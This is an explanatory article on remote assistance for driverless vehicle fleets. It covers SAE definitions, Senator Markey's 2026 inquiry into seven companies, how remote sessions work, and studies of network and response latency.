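# Remote assistance and technical supervision of driverless vehicle fleets

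## What is remote assistance, and why does a driverless car need it?

Remote assistance is the help that a person in an operations centre gives a driverless vehicle over a data link when its software cannot work out how to continue a trip. The person supplies information or advice, and the software still does the driving. Robotaxi companies such as Waymo and Zoox use remote assistance, and so does Aurora, which runs driverless trucks.

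A robotaxi may come up behind construction equipment in its lane, where the road crew has sprayed temporary lines leading round the equipment and onto the shoulder. Cars may not normally drive on the shoulder, but a human driver would understand that the crew meant traffic to follow the lines. The robotaxi has no driver to make that judgement, so it sends its camera images and other sensor data to a remote agent, who confirms that the shoulder is the way through. The car then follows the lines by itself. Darcyne Foldenauer, director of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry body that writes guidance for driverless fleets, gives this example in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*. Driverless trucks face similar problems. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, gives an unusual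 road closure as an example of a situation that calls for human judgement.

### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. Its international counterpart, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is due for revision, but the 2021 edition has not yet been replaced.

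An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that can perform the whole dynamic driving task for a sustained period. The dynamic driving task is what a driver does from moment to moment, which includes steering, accelerating, braking, watching the road, responding to what appears on it, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It doesn't include choosing the destination or departure time. The operational design domain is the set of conditions the developers built the system for, and it can be very narrow. One of SAE International's examples is a truck that carries parts from a sea port to a warehouse 30 miles away, along a prescribed route and only in daytime.

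At Level 4 on SAE International's scale from 0 to 5, the ADS performs the entire driving task within its domain. If a component fails or the vehicle is about to leave that domain, the ADS also brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the chance of a crash. Unlike Level 3, Level 4 does not require a human to be ready to take over at that point. SAE International allows the vehicle to stop in its current path, pull over to the shoulder, or drive back to the depot.

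A Level 4 car must be able to stop safely without a human, but the definition doesn't require it to finish every trip without one. Remote assistance helps it complete the trips it can't finish alone.

### Assistance and driving

SAE International defines remote assistance as the "event-driven provision" of information or advice by a remote human to a vehicle in driverless operation, so that the trip can continue when the automated driving system (ADS) meets a situation it cannot manage. SAE gives two examples. In one, a vehicle reaches unannounced roadworks and reports that it cannot get past. The remote assistant provides a new path, and the vehicle drives it. In the other, a vehicle stops for an object that appears too large to drive over. The assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed.

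In remote driving, a remote driver performs some or all of the driving task in real time. The remote driver brakes, steers, accelerates or changes gear, and has the authority to overrule the ADS. Many people call this "teleoperation", a word that SAE International avoids because writers use it inconsistently. Remote assistance differs in that the ADS performs all of the driving task while the vehicle moves, even when it is acting on a remote assistant's advice.

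AVSC (2023) based its best practice for remote assistance on the same distinction. It describes the agent as giving guidance, suggestions or recommendations without directly controlling the vehicle, and calls the conditions that prompt a request "triggers". A companion document on training, AVSC (2026), followed in August 2026. The consortium's members include the companies that the guidance concerns, and Interiano writes that Aurora "led the charge" to create the definitions. The industry therefore played a large part in writing the text it now cites to show that its staff do not drive. However, the text closely follows SAE International's definition, and Waymo reports that the certification body TÜV SÜD checked in 2025 whether its agents' work counted as assistance under that definition.

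The boundary is less clear than either document suggests. Manoeuvre planning is on SAE International's own list of driving subtasks, and an agent who draws a path round roadworks has done much of that planning. EUCAD's *Remote management operations* (2024), a briefing for a European symposium, addresses this by allowing assistance with the tactical functions of driving (which way to go round an obstacle) but never with the operational ones (how much to steer or brake). Under a similar European Union proposal to a United Nations working group, listed as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the ADS may need tactical support and still be performing the entire driving task. On this reading, the agent who draws the path is still an adviser because the ADS can refuse or alter the path and does the steering and braking.

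US senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies that, in practice, the difference between operating a vehicle and issuing specific directives to its ADS "can be difficult to discern" (Markey, 2026). This concern has some force when an agent lays out a route through a building site, but very little when an agent reports that a bag is empty.

Six of the seven companies replied that their remote staff do not drive the vehicles. Tesla, the exception, wrote that its operators may take direct control as a last resort, only when the vehicle is at or below 2 mph, and may then drive it at up to 10 mph. Under SAE International's definition, this is remote driving, even if it is brief.

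It is less clear whether a vehicle that relies on such a capability still qualifies as Level 4. A member of the committee responsible for J3016 told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) that a vehicle is Level 3 if it needs someone with a joystick to get it past an obstacle, and Level 4 if it needs only instructions. J3016 itself seems less strict. One of its examples is a Level 4 delivery vehicle that parks itself after a failure, after which a remote driver brings it back to its yard. The vehicle still counts as Level 4 because the ADS reached the safe stop on its own. Manufacturers also assign the level themselves, based on what they designed the system to do, and SAE International concedes that no set of tests could conclusively verify it.

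### Other jobs in the same room

Remote centres do several other things that are easy to confuse with assistance, partly because the same people often do them.

Monitoring is the most important of these. BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines it as continual oversight of a vehicle's operation from beyond line of sight, so a remote agent who waits for requests is not monitoring. SAE International notes that a person who notices a telephone ringing has not necessarily been monitoring it. Waymo compared its service to a "phone-a-friend" in *Fleet response* (2024) and said in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its agents do not continuously watch a vehicle or a group of vehicles. Tesla's operators watch a queue of help requests and connect to a car only when internal software assigns it to them. Zoox is harder to classify because its general counsel, Christopher Nalevanko, wrote both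 that the remote team "monitors" the fleet and that its members are not "in the loop" until a request arrives.

Definitions of remote assistance differ on whether it includes passenger support. AVSC treats the two as separate, whereas BSI (2023) includes help for occupants and other road users in its definition. Company practice also varies. A Tesla operator may talk to a rider over two-way audio, while Motional's agents have no access to cabin cameras or sound.

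SAE International uses "dispatch" to mean putting a vehicle into driverless service. Choosing the vehicle's destinations is part of dispatch, even when the same person also provides remote assistance, so a Tesla operator who changes a car's destination is dispatching at that moment. Markey compared remote agents to aircraft dispatchers, but Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations and a former naval aviator, rejected the comparison because aircraft dispatchers follow a flight from start to finish. Aurora compared its specialists to trucking dispatchers instead, with Interiano writing that they advise a truck much as traditional dispatch advises a human trucker.

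Roadside recovery is the fallback when remote help fails. At Motional, for example, the vehicle stays in its minimal risk condition and the company may send field staff to it. At Waymo, a specialised Event Response Team remotely handles collisions and deals with police, riders and tow trucks. Waymo counts this team among its remote assistance agents, along with people who check whether a cabin is occupied or clean, so its "remote assistance" headcount covers much more than advising stuck cars.

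### Why a capable system still needs help

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that developers generally program these vehicles to stop and request remote assistance when the software is unsure what to do. This is a sensible default, since a wrong guess can hurt someone and a stop usually only causes a delay. But even a system that drives very well can stop fairly often in a busy city, because it keeps encountering situations its developers did not plan for.

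Some of those scenes are ambiguous. The sensors detect the bag in the road but don't establish whether it matters. Dark traffic lights raise a similar difficulty. Waymo designs its ADS to treat them as four-way stops, but the car may still request confirmation before it crosses. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals during the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025. Although the software already contained the right rule, requests to confirm its use came in faster than staff could promptly answer them.

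Blocked lanes are a different sort of problem, because the scene may be clear and waiting may be safe and legal, but the wait may not end. Motional describes a car stuck in a congested pick-up zone, where the agent can suggest two lane changes in a row to reach an outer lane instead of waiting for the traffic to clear. Help with unusual static obstacles made up about 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 and makes up about 6% now, which the company credits to better lane-changing and avoidance. These shares are good evidence that the reasons for calling have changed, but weak evidence about how often the cars call, because Motional did not publish the totals.

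In the third group of cases, the vehicle can continue only by doing something the rules normally forbid, as with the painted lines on the shoulder. People often bend traffic rules, usually sensibly. A developer could give the ADS general permission to do the same, but would then have to rely on its decisions on every street where that permission might apply. Asking a person limits the exception to one place and one moment. May Mobility, which runs driverless vehicles for transit agencies and ride-hailing firms, works more or less this way. Its agents suggest or approve choices that may take the vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior".

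Not every request comes from a car that is stuck. Waymo's ADS also sends one when more context might be useful "even if the ADS can confidently proceed", and the company states that the system resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent has answered. This is broader than SAE International's definition, which covers only situations that the ADS cannot manage, and it makes a raw count of requests a poor measure of how often a car needs a person. (What happens during a session, from request to next move, is the subject of the next section.)

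Koopman concludes in AutoVision News that the purpose of remote assistance is to keep vehicles in service, and that frequent calls are more a problem for a company's costs than for safety. Koopman sees more danger when a vehicle doesn't call because it "is driving confused without realizing it". Koopman's view seems right if the stopped car is in a harmless place, but a minimal risk condition can be a stop in a live traffic lane.

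### The Markey inquiry

The fullest public account of how American companies handle remote assistance comes from Markey's inquiry. On 3 February 2026 the senator, a Massachusetts Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee, sent 14 questions to each of seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Eleven concerned the remote operation: what agents may do, whether they ever drive, how often they help, where they work, how long the delay on the link is, and how the company screens them, keeps them sober, secures the connection and logs their work. In the other three, he asked about crashes in which remote assistance had played a part, about training and fatigue, and for copies of internal policies, including the number of vehicles per agent. Waymo's chief safety officer disclosed at a Senate hearing the next day that some of the company's agents work in the Philippines,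 according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

Aurora and Waymo replied on 17 February; May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox on 3 March; and Tesla on 26 March. Markey's staff sent follow-up questions, which produced several of the delay figures. On 31 March, Markey's office released the replies with a letter to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle safety regulator, and a short report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The report compares the companies' answers and presents five findings, on the frequency of help, overseas staff, driving licences, delay, and whether an ADS really does reject bad advice. The last finding draws on one federal crash-safety investigation, but the report describes no inspection of company logs and no tests by Markey's office.

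The letters are the companies' own accounts, and the companies wanted to persuade. Policy or legal staff signed six of the seven, and the person who runs operations signed Waymo's. Markey wanted to persuade too, and was already preparing legislation when the report came out. The letters are most useful where the companies commit themselves to something specific, such as Tesla's 10 mph limit or Waymo's staff in the Philippines, and least useful where they give general assurances of safety.

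They also have large gaps. Waymo and May Mobility declared three of the 14 answers confidential: how often agents help, which crashes involved them, and the internal policies. Tesla left out the same three and its answer on delay. Nuro sent a three-page narrative instead of numbered answers. All seven companies refused to disclose how often agents help, which would be the most informative figure on how much these vehicles depend on people.

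## What happens between a vehicle's request and its next move?

The companies told Markey far more about how sessions work than about how often they happen, and their accounts mostly agree on the order of events. The ADS detects a problem, sends a request and keeps the vehicle safe while it waits. An agent looks at the scene and answers, and the ADS checks the answer before acting on it.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a very short session in its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the prompt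 "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, wrongly replied "No", and the car drove on past the bus. There was no crash.

### What sets off a request

An automated driving system may request help when it cannot identify something with confidence, when its way is blocked, or when it detects a possible collision. Waymo designed its collision alerts to reach an agent in about 100 milliseconds so that the agent can confirm what happened. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the car should pull over whether or not the agent confirms the collision. Tesla riders can also ask for help, and their requests go to the same operators who assist the cars.

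None of the seven companies told Markey what rule its software uses to decide that a vehicle is stuck. In *Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs*, Le Large, Brecht and colleagues (2025) used a very simple rule, in which a simulated car called for help once it had stood still for 25 seconds. They suggest a longer limit near traffic lights or in a jam, since a short one would make the car call for help at every red light. However, a longer limit would also let a stuck car hold up traffic for longer before it called. Waymo's cars request help before they are stuck, which avoids some of that delay but produces many more requests.

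Any such rule depends on the software detecting that something is wrong. In April and May 2026, Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. On 18 May alone, seven passed between the cones closing off a lane. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, says the software had failed to recognise the construction zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. A car that hasn't recognised a construction zone has nothing to trigger a request for help with it. Besides better recognition, the remedy included "more Remote Assistance capability" for cars that had already entered a construction zone.

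The remedy did not prevent three more Waymo cars from entering a construction closure on Highway 101, and California barred the company from the state's freeways starting 11 November 2026, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo issued another recall on 20 November. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that this recall covers both closed freeway lanes and intersections where an officer directs traffic by hand.

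A person who could start a session might catch some of these mistakes, but most of the companies describe sessions that only a vehicle or a rider can start. Zoox was a partial exception, because its remote assistants had a role closer to supervising the vehicles than to answering their requests. NHTSA (2025) exempted the company's purpose-built robotaxis from some federal safety standards until August 2026, allowing them on public roads. One condition was that a trained remote assistant stay attentive at all times, ready to make any of the vehicles stop, stay stopped or pull over.

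### Waiting for an agent

According to Motional's letter, its cars normally make a controlled stop and then request help, and most interactions take place while the car is stationary or moving very slowly. Waymo's ADS keeps making its own decisions while it waits, so the car may have dealt with the problem by the time an agent has looked at it. Stopping in lane is a poor option for a truck on a freeway, and Aurora's trucks are meant to pull off the road if no specialist responds.

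Waymo matches each request with a free agent certified for that type of request. Agents take a separate test for each task, and their accounts give them access only to the tools for tasks they have passed. The easiest tasks include checking whether a cabin is empty or clean, and the harder ones include suggesting a path around an obstacle. After a session, the agent returns to a general pool, and their next request may come from any car in the fleet. If an agent logs out for a break, the system passes the work to another agent.

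Zoox tracks how busy its remote agents, which it calls "tacticians", are at each of its centres. It can move sessions between centres, bring in more staff, or reduce the number of robotaxis available to riders.

Handling requests one car at a time has a drawback when cars block each other, as some robotaxis did during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each vehicle as independent. An agent may give one car a suitable path, only for it to get stuck behind another car.

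### What the agent sees

An agent from a general pool knows nothing about the trip so far, so the screen has to supply the context. At Zoox, the request appeared as a short message in a small coloured window at the side of the technician's screen, according to a 2024 New York Times article that NextDraft's *Me and My RC* quotes. Waymo's agents get live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car perceives around it, and they can rewind the video to see how the situation arose. Zoox's tacticians see and hear what the ADS does, and see its planned next move. Motional's agents receive the car's proposed plan along with the view from its exterior sensors.

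The agent needs both the video and the software's 3D picture of the scene, because the problem is often a difference between them. If the video shows smoke and the 3D picture shows a solid object, the agent can tell at once why the car has stopped. Le Large and colleagues built a research interface with the same two views, placing the video above an interactive model of the scene and the approval buttons below.

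### From one-word answers to drawn paths

The least directive way for an agent to help is to give the ADS information about the scene and let it determine its next move. If cones stand in an unusual pattern, a Waymo car may send the agent a question about which lane they are meant to close. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) takes the same approach with a research interface in which the operator selects an object on the screen and labels it as free space, a static object or a dynamic one.

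Approving a plan gives the agent a slightly larger role. The vehicle still proposes the manoeuvre, but the agent accepts or rejects it. Motional's agents mostly approve plans or suggest other ones, and May Mobility's do much the same.

When the agent suggests a different plan, the ADS still works out the details. Waymo's agents can ask a car to use a particular lane. They can also mark a lane as closed, which Waymo describes as an indirect way to influence the path. Formally, the agent is describing the road, but in practice this sends the car somewhere else.

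The most directive advice is a path on the map, which Waymo's agents propose only in the most complex situations. The New York Times article describes a Zoox technician drawing a line with a mouse to send a car around a construction zone. Tesla's operators may change a car's trajectory or path, though Tesla did not tell Markey how they enter the change.

| Kind of input | Example | Companies that describe it |
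|---|---|---|
| Answering a question about the scene | Which lane do the cones close? | Waymo, Zoox |
| Approving the vehicle's plan | Yes to a proposed manoeuvre | Motional, May Mobility |
| Suggesting another plan | Two lane changes instead of waiting | Motional, May Mobility, Waymo |
| Drawing or changing a path | A line around roadworks | Waymo, Zoox, Tesla |

The table omits Aurora and Nuro because their letters are too general to classify them. Aurora's specialists give "information or advice", and Nuro's give "limited, structured input". Tesla also has low-speed commands that go beyond advice.

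The order in the table is a poor guide to how much is at stake. In Austin, "No" was about the least directive input possible, yet it sent a car past a school bus that was loading children. Drawing a path looks far more like driving, but the ADS can check the path against every obstacle it detects. A rule that covered only drawn paths would not apply to the Austin case.

Agents seem to prefer choosing a path to drawing one. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compared three ways of guiding a simulated vehicle past roadworks: choosing among paths the vehicle offered, setting waypoints for it to follow, and specifying the whole trajectory. Participants rated choosing a path best on every measure, and waypoints ranked above full trajectories overall. But the simulator always offered at least one good path. A real car may need help because all of its own plans are bad, and *Introducing ROADS* recommends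 waypoints as the fallback for that case. Waymo's practice of keeping drawn paths for the hardest scenes is consistent with this.

### How the planner uses the answer

The planner is the part of the ADS that turns a picture of the road into a path for the car. In a job advertisement for a *Senior/Staff Motion Planning Engineer, Teleguidance*, Zoox describes remote guidance as "human sensor" data that its vehicles fuse into their planning in real time. On this view, the person is another source of evidence, alongside the cameras and radar. Zoox doesn't explain in the advertisement how much weight its vehicles give the person's guidance when it conflicts with the other evidence.

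Le Large and colleagues published a more complete design. Their planner tries to make as much progress as it can along a reference line through the lane while staying close to that line. It has to respect two sorts of limit. One is the left and right edges of the space it may use. The other is a point that the car may not pass, such as a stop line, which they write as

$$\theta_k - \theta_{\text{stop}} \leq 0$$

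Here $\theta_k$ is how far along the line the car will be at step $k$ of its plan, and $\theta_{\text{stop}}$ is the furthest it may go. An object across the lane stops the car in the same way as a stop line. The operator moves the limits, and the planner then computes a new path inside them and sends it back for approval. If the operator rejects the path, the operator adjusts the limits and the planner computes another. Until approval arrives, the planner keeps instructing the car to stand still.

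In a simulated test, a car mistook a smoking manhole cover for an obstacle. It stopped 6 seconds into the run and requested help at 31 seconds. The operator moved the stopping point to the far side of the manhole at 57 seconds, approved the new path at 61 seconds and handed control back at 78 seconds.

The session therefore lasted 47 seconds, and the operator spent more than half of that understanding the scene and entering a single correction. This suggests that the human part of a session can take much longer than the computing, although one simulated run doesn't show how long commercial responses take. Waymo told Markey that its answers take "a matter of seconds" on average.

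In a second scenario, a concrete barrier had fallen off a truck, and the car could not get past it without breaking a traffic rule. The operator widened the area the car was allowed to use, and the planner found a way around. The same mechanism handles both a perception error and a justified exception to the rules.

In this design, the car is outside the conditions it was built for, so the operator watches the whole manoeuvre and can stop it at any moment. The operator's console repeats the approval signal continuously to guard against connection errors. Waymo's agents, by contrast, return to the pool once a car has taken their advice and proceeds.

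Other researchers want to let people instruct a planner in ordinary language. *When Stopping Fails* (2026), which covers human help for vehicles when a minimal risk stop doesn't solve the problem, cites work from the same year on vision-language-action models, which take in images and text and produce driving actions. A person would still have to give the instruction. Research on models that answer the requests themselves seems to be at a much earlier stage, and the companies describe a less direct form of automation. Motional turns path plans that its agents have reviewed into training data, so that the ADS can learn to handle similar cases without requesting help.

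### Acceptance, delay and refusal

All seven companies told Markey that the ADS makes the final decision. May Mobility was the most specific, saying its system can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. Motional and Waymo each gave an example of how this works.

In Motional's example, a car is stuck in a congested pick-up area. The car detects that the situation is unusual, stops, and sends a request with a description of the scene and its own plan. The agent can approve that plan. If the plan is to wait for the traffic to clear, the agent may instead request two consecutive lane changes to get past the blockage.

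The ADS then looks at its surroundings again at the moment of each move. A gap that was open when the agent looked may have closed, so the car waits for another one or, if an object is in the planned path, doesn't go at all. The agent has chosen the lane, while the ADS chooses when to enter it and how sharply to steer. (The company presents this as a typical case rather than a record of a particular trip.)

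A video in Waymo's 2024 explainer shows an agent suggesting a path and the car waiting because it has spotted a cyclist about to enter that path. When the road is clear, the car backs up to make space. The agent then proposes that it merge back onto the road, and it does. The video appears to show the blocked, narrow street that the explainer also describes, where a truck needed room and the agent guided the car onto a private driveway, which Waymo's cars traditionally avoid.

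The cyclist example shows why the ADS has to check a suggestion at the moment of the manoeuvre. The suggestion may have been good when the agent made it, and it became dangerous only because someone rode into the scene. A remote agent could not reliably prevent that, but the ADS could detect the cyclist without advice.

However, Waymo chose this favourable example for a promotional video, and it involves a danger that sensors detect well. The check is weaker when the agent's answer concerns the thing the software was unsure about. In the manhole simulation, the new path had to run straight through what the car still perceived as an obstacle, because the operator was telling it that the perception was mistaken. If an ADS rejected every answer that conflicted with its sensors, it would be safe from bad advice but unable to use much of the good advice.

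### When the first answer is not enough

Some sessions need a more senior person. Motional keeps supervisors on site for this purpose. Waymo sends such cases to its Event Response Team, made up of its most senior agents, who work only from the United States. After a crash, the team also collects the data that regulators require.

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica, California, braked but struck a 9-year-old who had run out between stopped cars near a school. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) records that the child had minor injuries and walked to the kerb, while the car stopped in its lane. A remote agent in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to move to the side of the road, where it stayed until police arrived.

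NTSB doesn't identify the agent's team, but by Waymo's description this was a job for Event Response. NTSB also doesn't explain why the car waited in the lane for directions when Waymo designs its cars to pull over by themselves after a collision. There may be a good reason, since a car that moves immediately after hitting someone could do further harm.

If advice fails, someone has to move the vehicle, either remotely, as Tesla allows, or in person. Waymo may send its Roadside Assistance crew to retrieve the car manually. Under Zoox's exemption, NHTSA required the company to keep people available at all times to go to any vehicle and move it to a safe place. The company also had to notify the agency whenever a vehicle was stuck in a travel lane for more than two minutes and needed outside help.

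### Why the number of requests is a poor measure

The share of Motional's requests that involved static obstacles fell from about 90% to about 6%, one of the best-known figures about requests and an easy one to misread. If other requests stayed equally common per mile, total requests per mile fell by almost 90%, but if the total stayed the same, other requests became more than nine times as common. Both readings fit the published percentages, and they give opposite impressions of how the cars are doing.

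Waymo's claim that its ADS resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers depends partly on the agents' speed, because a slower answer gives the ADS more time to resolve the request itself. Since Waymo's agents answer within seconds on average, the claim suggests that most requests concern brief doubts, such as whether a car ahead is parked or only waiting. The claim is less informative about the remaining requests, which may include some that the ADS could never have resolved alone.

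Early requests also distort comparisons between companies. One company's cars might request help ten times in 1,000 miles but withdraw nine of the requests, while another's request help only when they are stuck, which happens twice in the same distance. By raw count, the first company looks five times as dependent on people, although its agents answer half as many requests. A company could lower its count by programming its cars to request help later, but this would make the service worse if the cars then spent longer stopped in traffic.

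Software settings can change the number of requests even when the cars drive no better. After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo said it had introduced confirmation checks at dark traffic lights as an early precaution, and that they no longer suited the size of its fleet. It began giving the cars information about power cuts so they could cross more decisively. Requests at dark signals should now fall, mainly because Waymo has decided that its cars can follow an existing rule with less confirmation.

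The companies don't count the same things either. Aurora starts recording a session when a specialist opens the assistance software, so a request that lapsed before then might not be counted. Zoox's exemption required a monthly report of every unplanned confirmation or piece of guidance from a remote assistant, so its count covers answers rather than requests. May Mobility argued in its letter that without a standard definition such figures are not comparable and could mislead. This is correct, though the argument also suited the company, which didn't want to publish its own figures. Markey had also asked for a more useful figure, the proportion of sessions in which human input changed the vehicle's driving plan, but none of the companies provided it.

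## How much delay is there, and when does it matter?

Remote assistance involves two delays of very different lengths. One-way latency is the time information takes to travel between the vehicle and the remote agent, usually a fraction of a second. Response time, from the vehicle's request to the arrival of an answer, is normally measured in seconds because it includes the wait for a free agent and the time the agent needs to look and decide.

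Markey asked the companies how long a request waits before a person starts work on it and how long the vehicle then takes to carry out an instruction, which together approximate response time. Most of the companies that gave figures reported one-way latency instead. These are the most precise public figures, but they measure a smaller delay. Waymo's letter gives only an inexact "matter of seconds" for the full exchange. Motional measures how long its agents take to connect to a car and resolve its request, but did not publish the results.

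### Where the time goes

Each step in the loop between vehicle and agent adds delay. A camera captures the scene, an onboard computer compresses the video, the mobile network carries it to the operations centre (the uplink), and a screen displays it. The agent then interprets the scene and decides what to do. The network carries the answer back (the downlink), and the vehicle acts on it.

Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, timed this loop on a remotely driven research car in Luxembourg. They put motion sensors on the operator's and the car's steering wheels, a small light in front of the car's camera, and a light detector on the operator's screen. Excluding the human part, the loop took about 500 milliseconds.

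| Stage | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Camera | 120 ms |
| Preparing the video | 39 ms |
| Uplink | 15 ms |
| Decoding and display | 19 ms |
| Reading the operator's wheel and processing the command | 25 ms |
| Downlink | 10 ms |
| Steering the car | 270 ms |

Provost and colleagues estimated the camera and steering figures by subtracting the other stages from the total. Even so, the network clearly accounted for only about 25 ms of the 500 ms delay. Switching from 4G to 5G saved only 10 to 20 ms, partly because the local 5G service still used the 4G core network.

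These were easy conditions for a network, since the car stood still in a car park near the operator's building. Delays can be much longer when the car is moving. Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026), in *Driving Through the Network*, cite one American study that measured an average of 82 ms over 4G in city driving, and another that recorded up to 358 ms.

In the final stage of remote assistance, the ADS makes a new plan and waits for a safe moment to carry it out. This could take much longer than the 270 ms needed to turn the wheels on command in remote driving. The human stage can be even longer. In Le Large and colleagues' simulation of the smoking manhole, 26 seconds passed between the car's request and the operator's correction.

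### What the companies disclosed

Waymo gave its figures in its letter and repeated them on its blog. May Mobility gave its usual range in its letter, and Senator Edward J. Markey's office obtained the other numbers through follow-up questions.

| Company | Disclosed latency | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | One-way medians |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | Typical range, vehicle to centre |
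| May Mobility | 500 ms | Worst case |
| Nuro | 200 ms | One-way, apparently an average |
| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to agent, 80 ms back | One-way, apparently averages |
| Zoox | 333 ms | Worst case |
| Aurora, Tesla | None | |

Markey's office concluded that each company appears to have set its own safety threshold. This is a fair complaint, since no federal rule sets one, but the figures aren't enough to rank the companies. May Mobility's worst-case latency is more than three times its usual latency. Waymo gave a median but didn't disclose how much longer its slower transmissions take, so its worst case could be better or worse than May Mobility's.

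Delay can also differ by direction. Motional's 300 ms, the longest ordinary delay in the table, covers only the trip from vehicle to agent, and the round trip takes 380 ms. Waymo's round trip takes roughly 300 ms for American centres and 500 ms for foreign ones, if the two directions are equally fast. Motional's imbalance is unsurprising, because the vehicle sends video to the agent and receives only a short message back.

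More seriously, none of the companies explained where its measurement starts and stops. The Luxembourg car's video delay would be 15 ms if measured only across the network, but 193 ms if measured from the event in front of the camera to the picture on the screen. That difference is almost as large as the spread between the companies' ordinary figures. Waymo defines latency as the time needed to "transmit a piece of information", which suggests that it leaves out the camera, but the company doesn't say so.

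Waymo compares its latency to the blink of an eye, which lasts 100 to 400 ms. Whether a delay that long is safe depends on what the car is doing in the meantime.

### How far a car travels during the delay

The distance a car covers before a remote command can take effect is its speed multiplied by the delay:

$$d = v \times t$$

At 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, a car covers about 6.7 m during a half-second round-trip delay. At 10 mph it covers 2.2 m, and at 2 mph only 0.45 m. If a remote driver also needs one second to notice a hazard and react, the car travels about 20 m at 30 mph, 6.7 m at 10 mph and 1.3 m at 2 mph before it responds.

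This arithmetic helps explain Tesla's 2 mph and 10 mph limits on remote driving. The car also checks connection quality before it accepts an operator's commands. A truck at 65 mph would travel 14.5 m in the same half-second, even if the operator reacted instantly.

None of this applies directly to a car that drives itself while it waits for advice, because the ADS can brake without remote input. A stopped car covers no distance during the delay, but the traffic around it keeps moving, which causes a different problem.

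### What the remote-driving experiments found

Markey's office writes that a latency of only 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. It cites a 2019 simulator study, reprinted in full in Neumeier's doctoral thesis, *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios* (2023).

The study's 28 participants all had driving licences but no training as remote operators. They sat at three monitors with a steering wheel and pedals, and completed three tasks: a slalom between pylons, a simple winding road, and parking between other cars. Each person did every task with no added delay, a small delay and a large delay. The small delay held back the driver's commands by 150 ms and the picture by another 150 ms, or 300 ms for the full loop. The large delay was 300 ms in each direction, or 600 ms for the loop. The simulator itself added about 66 ms.

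With the large delay, the drivers' position in the lane varied about a third more than with no delay, on both the slalom and the winding road. The small delay did not make lane-keeping significantly worse on either, but people drove the slalom more slowly and reported a higher workload. In the parking task, at around 4 km/h (2.5 mph), neither delay made a significant difference to the driving.

So the 300 ms delay that clearly harmed lane-keeping was 300 ms each way. The study's abstract is imprecise about this, and so are some later accounts. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues, for instance, list the delays as 0, 150 and 300 ms. Anyone who takes 300 ms to be the round trip will think the study found serious harm at a delay where it found fairly mild effects. In the thesis, Neumeier considers a round trip below 300 ms good enough for skilled and trained operators.

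The word "dangerous" also overstates the evidence. The study included no other traffic, and its main results concerned lane-keeping, speed and workload rather than crashes. Neumeier and colleagues warned that even a small delay could become dangerous with other vehicles on the road, but they also thought trained operators might cope better than their participants. The study could therefore understate or overstate the danger of delay.

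When the delay varied along the route, 17 of the 28 participants complained that it was unpredictable. Nine made the same complaint about the large delay, even though it was constant. The study did not confirm earlier findings that a varying delay leads to worse driving than a constant one, but it compared the two on different roads.

Trautmannsheimer and colleagues tested harder situations in 2026, including roadworks, a faulty railway crossing and pedestrians getting off a bus. Their 25 participants drove a simulated car with 100 or 300 ms of added delay and with either poor or better video. The system itself had a delay of 413 ms, so the total was roughly 500 or 700 ms.

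The longer delay made drivers correct their steering more often but did not significantly reduce their speed. The crash rate was 2.29 times as high with 300 ms added as with 100 ms. This difference was not statistically significant either, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.69 to 7.55, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest fall in crashes to a very large rise and do not show that the extra delay is harmless. Participants crashed about 0.28 times per drive under the shorter delay with poor video, and the study had no condition with a very short delay for comparison.

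Video quality also mattered. With better video, drivers with 300 ms of added delay kept to within 2 km/h of their average speed under the best conditions, but the study could not establish this with poor video. A company that reports only its latency therefore leaves out a factor that affects how well a remote driver can cope.

Delay on a real car can be even longer. Testouri, Elghazaly and Frank (2025), in *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, recorded about 250 seconds of remote driving and found that the car sometimes took up to 750 ms to follow the operator's steering. They considered the system safe only below 20 km/h (12 mph). This limit was their judgement rather than the result of a safety trial, but it is reasonable because a car at that speed travels about 4 m in 750 ms.

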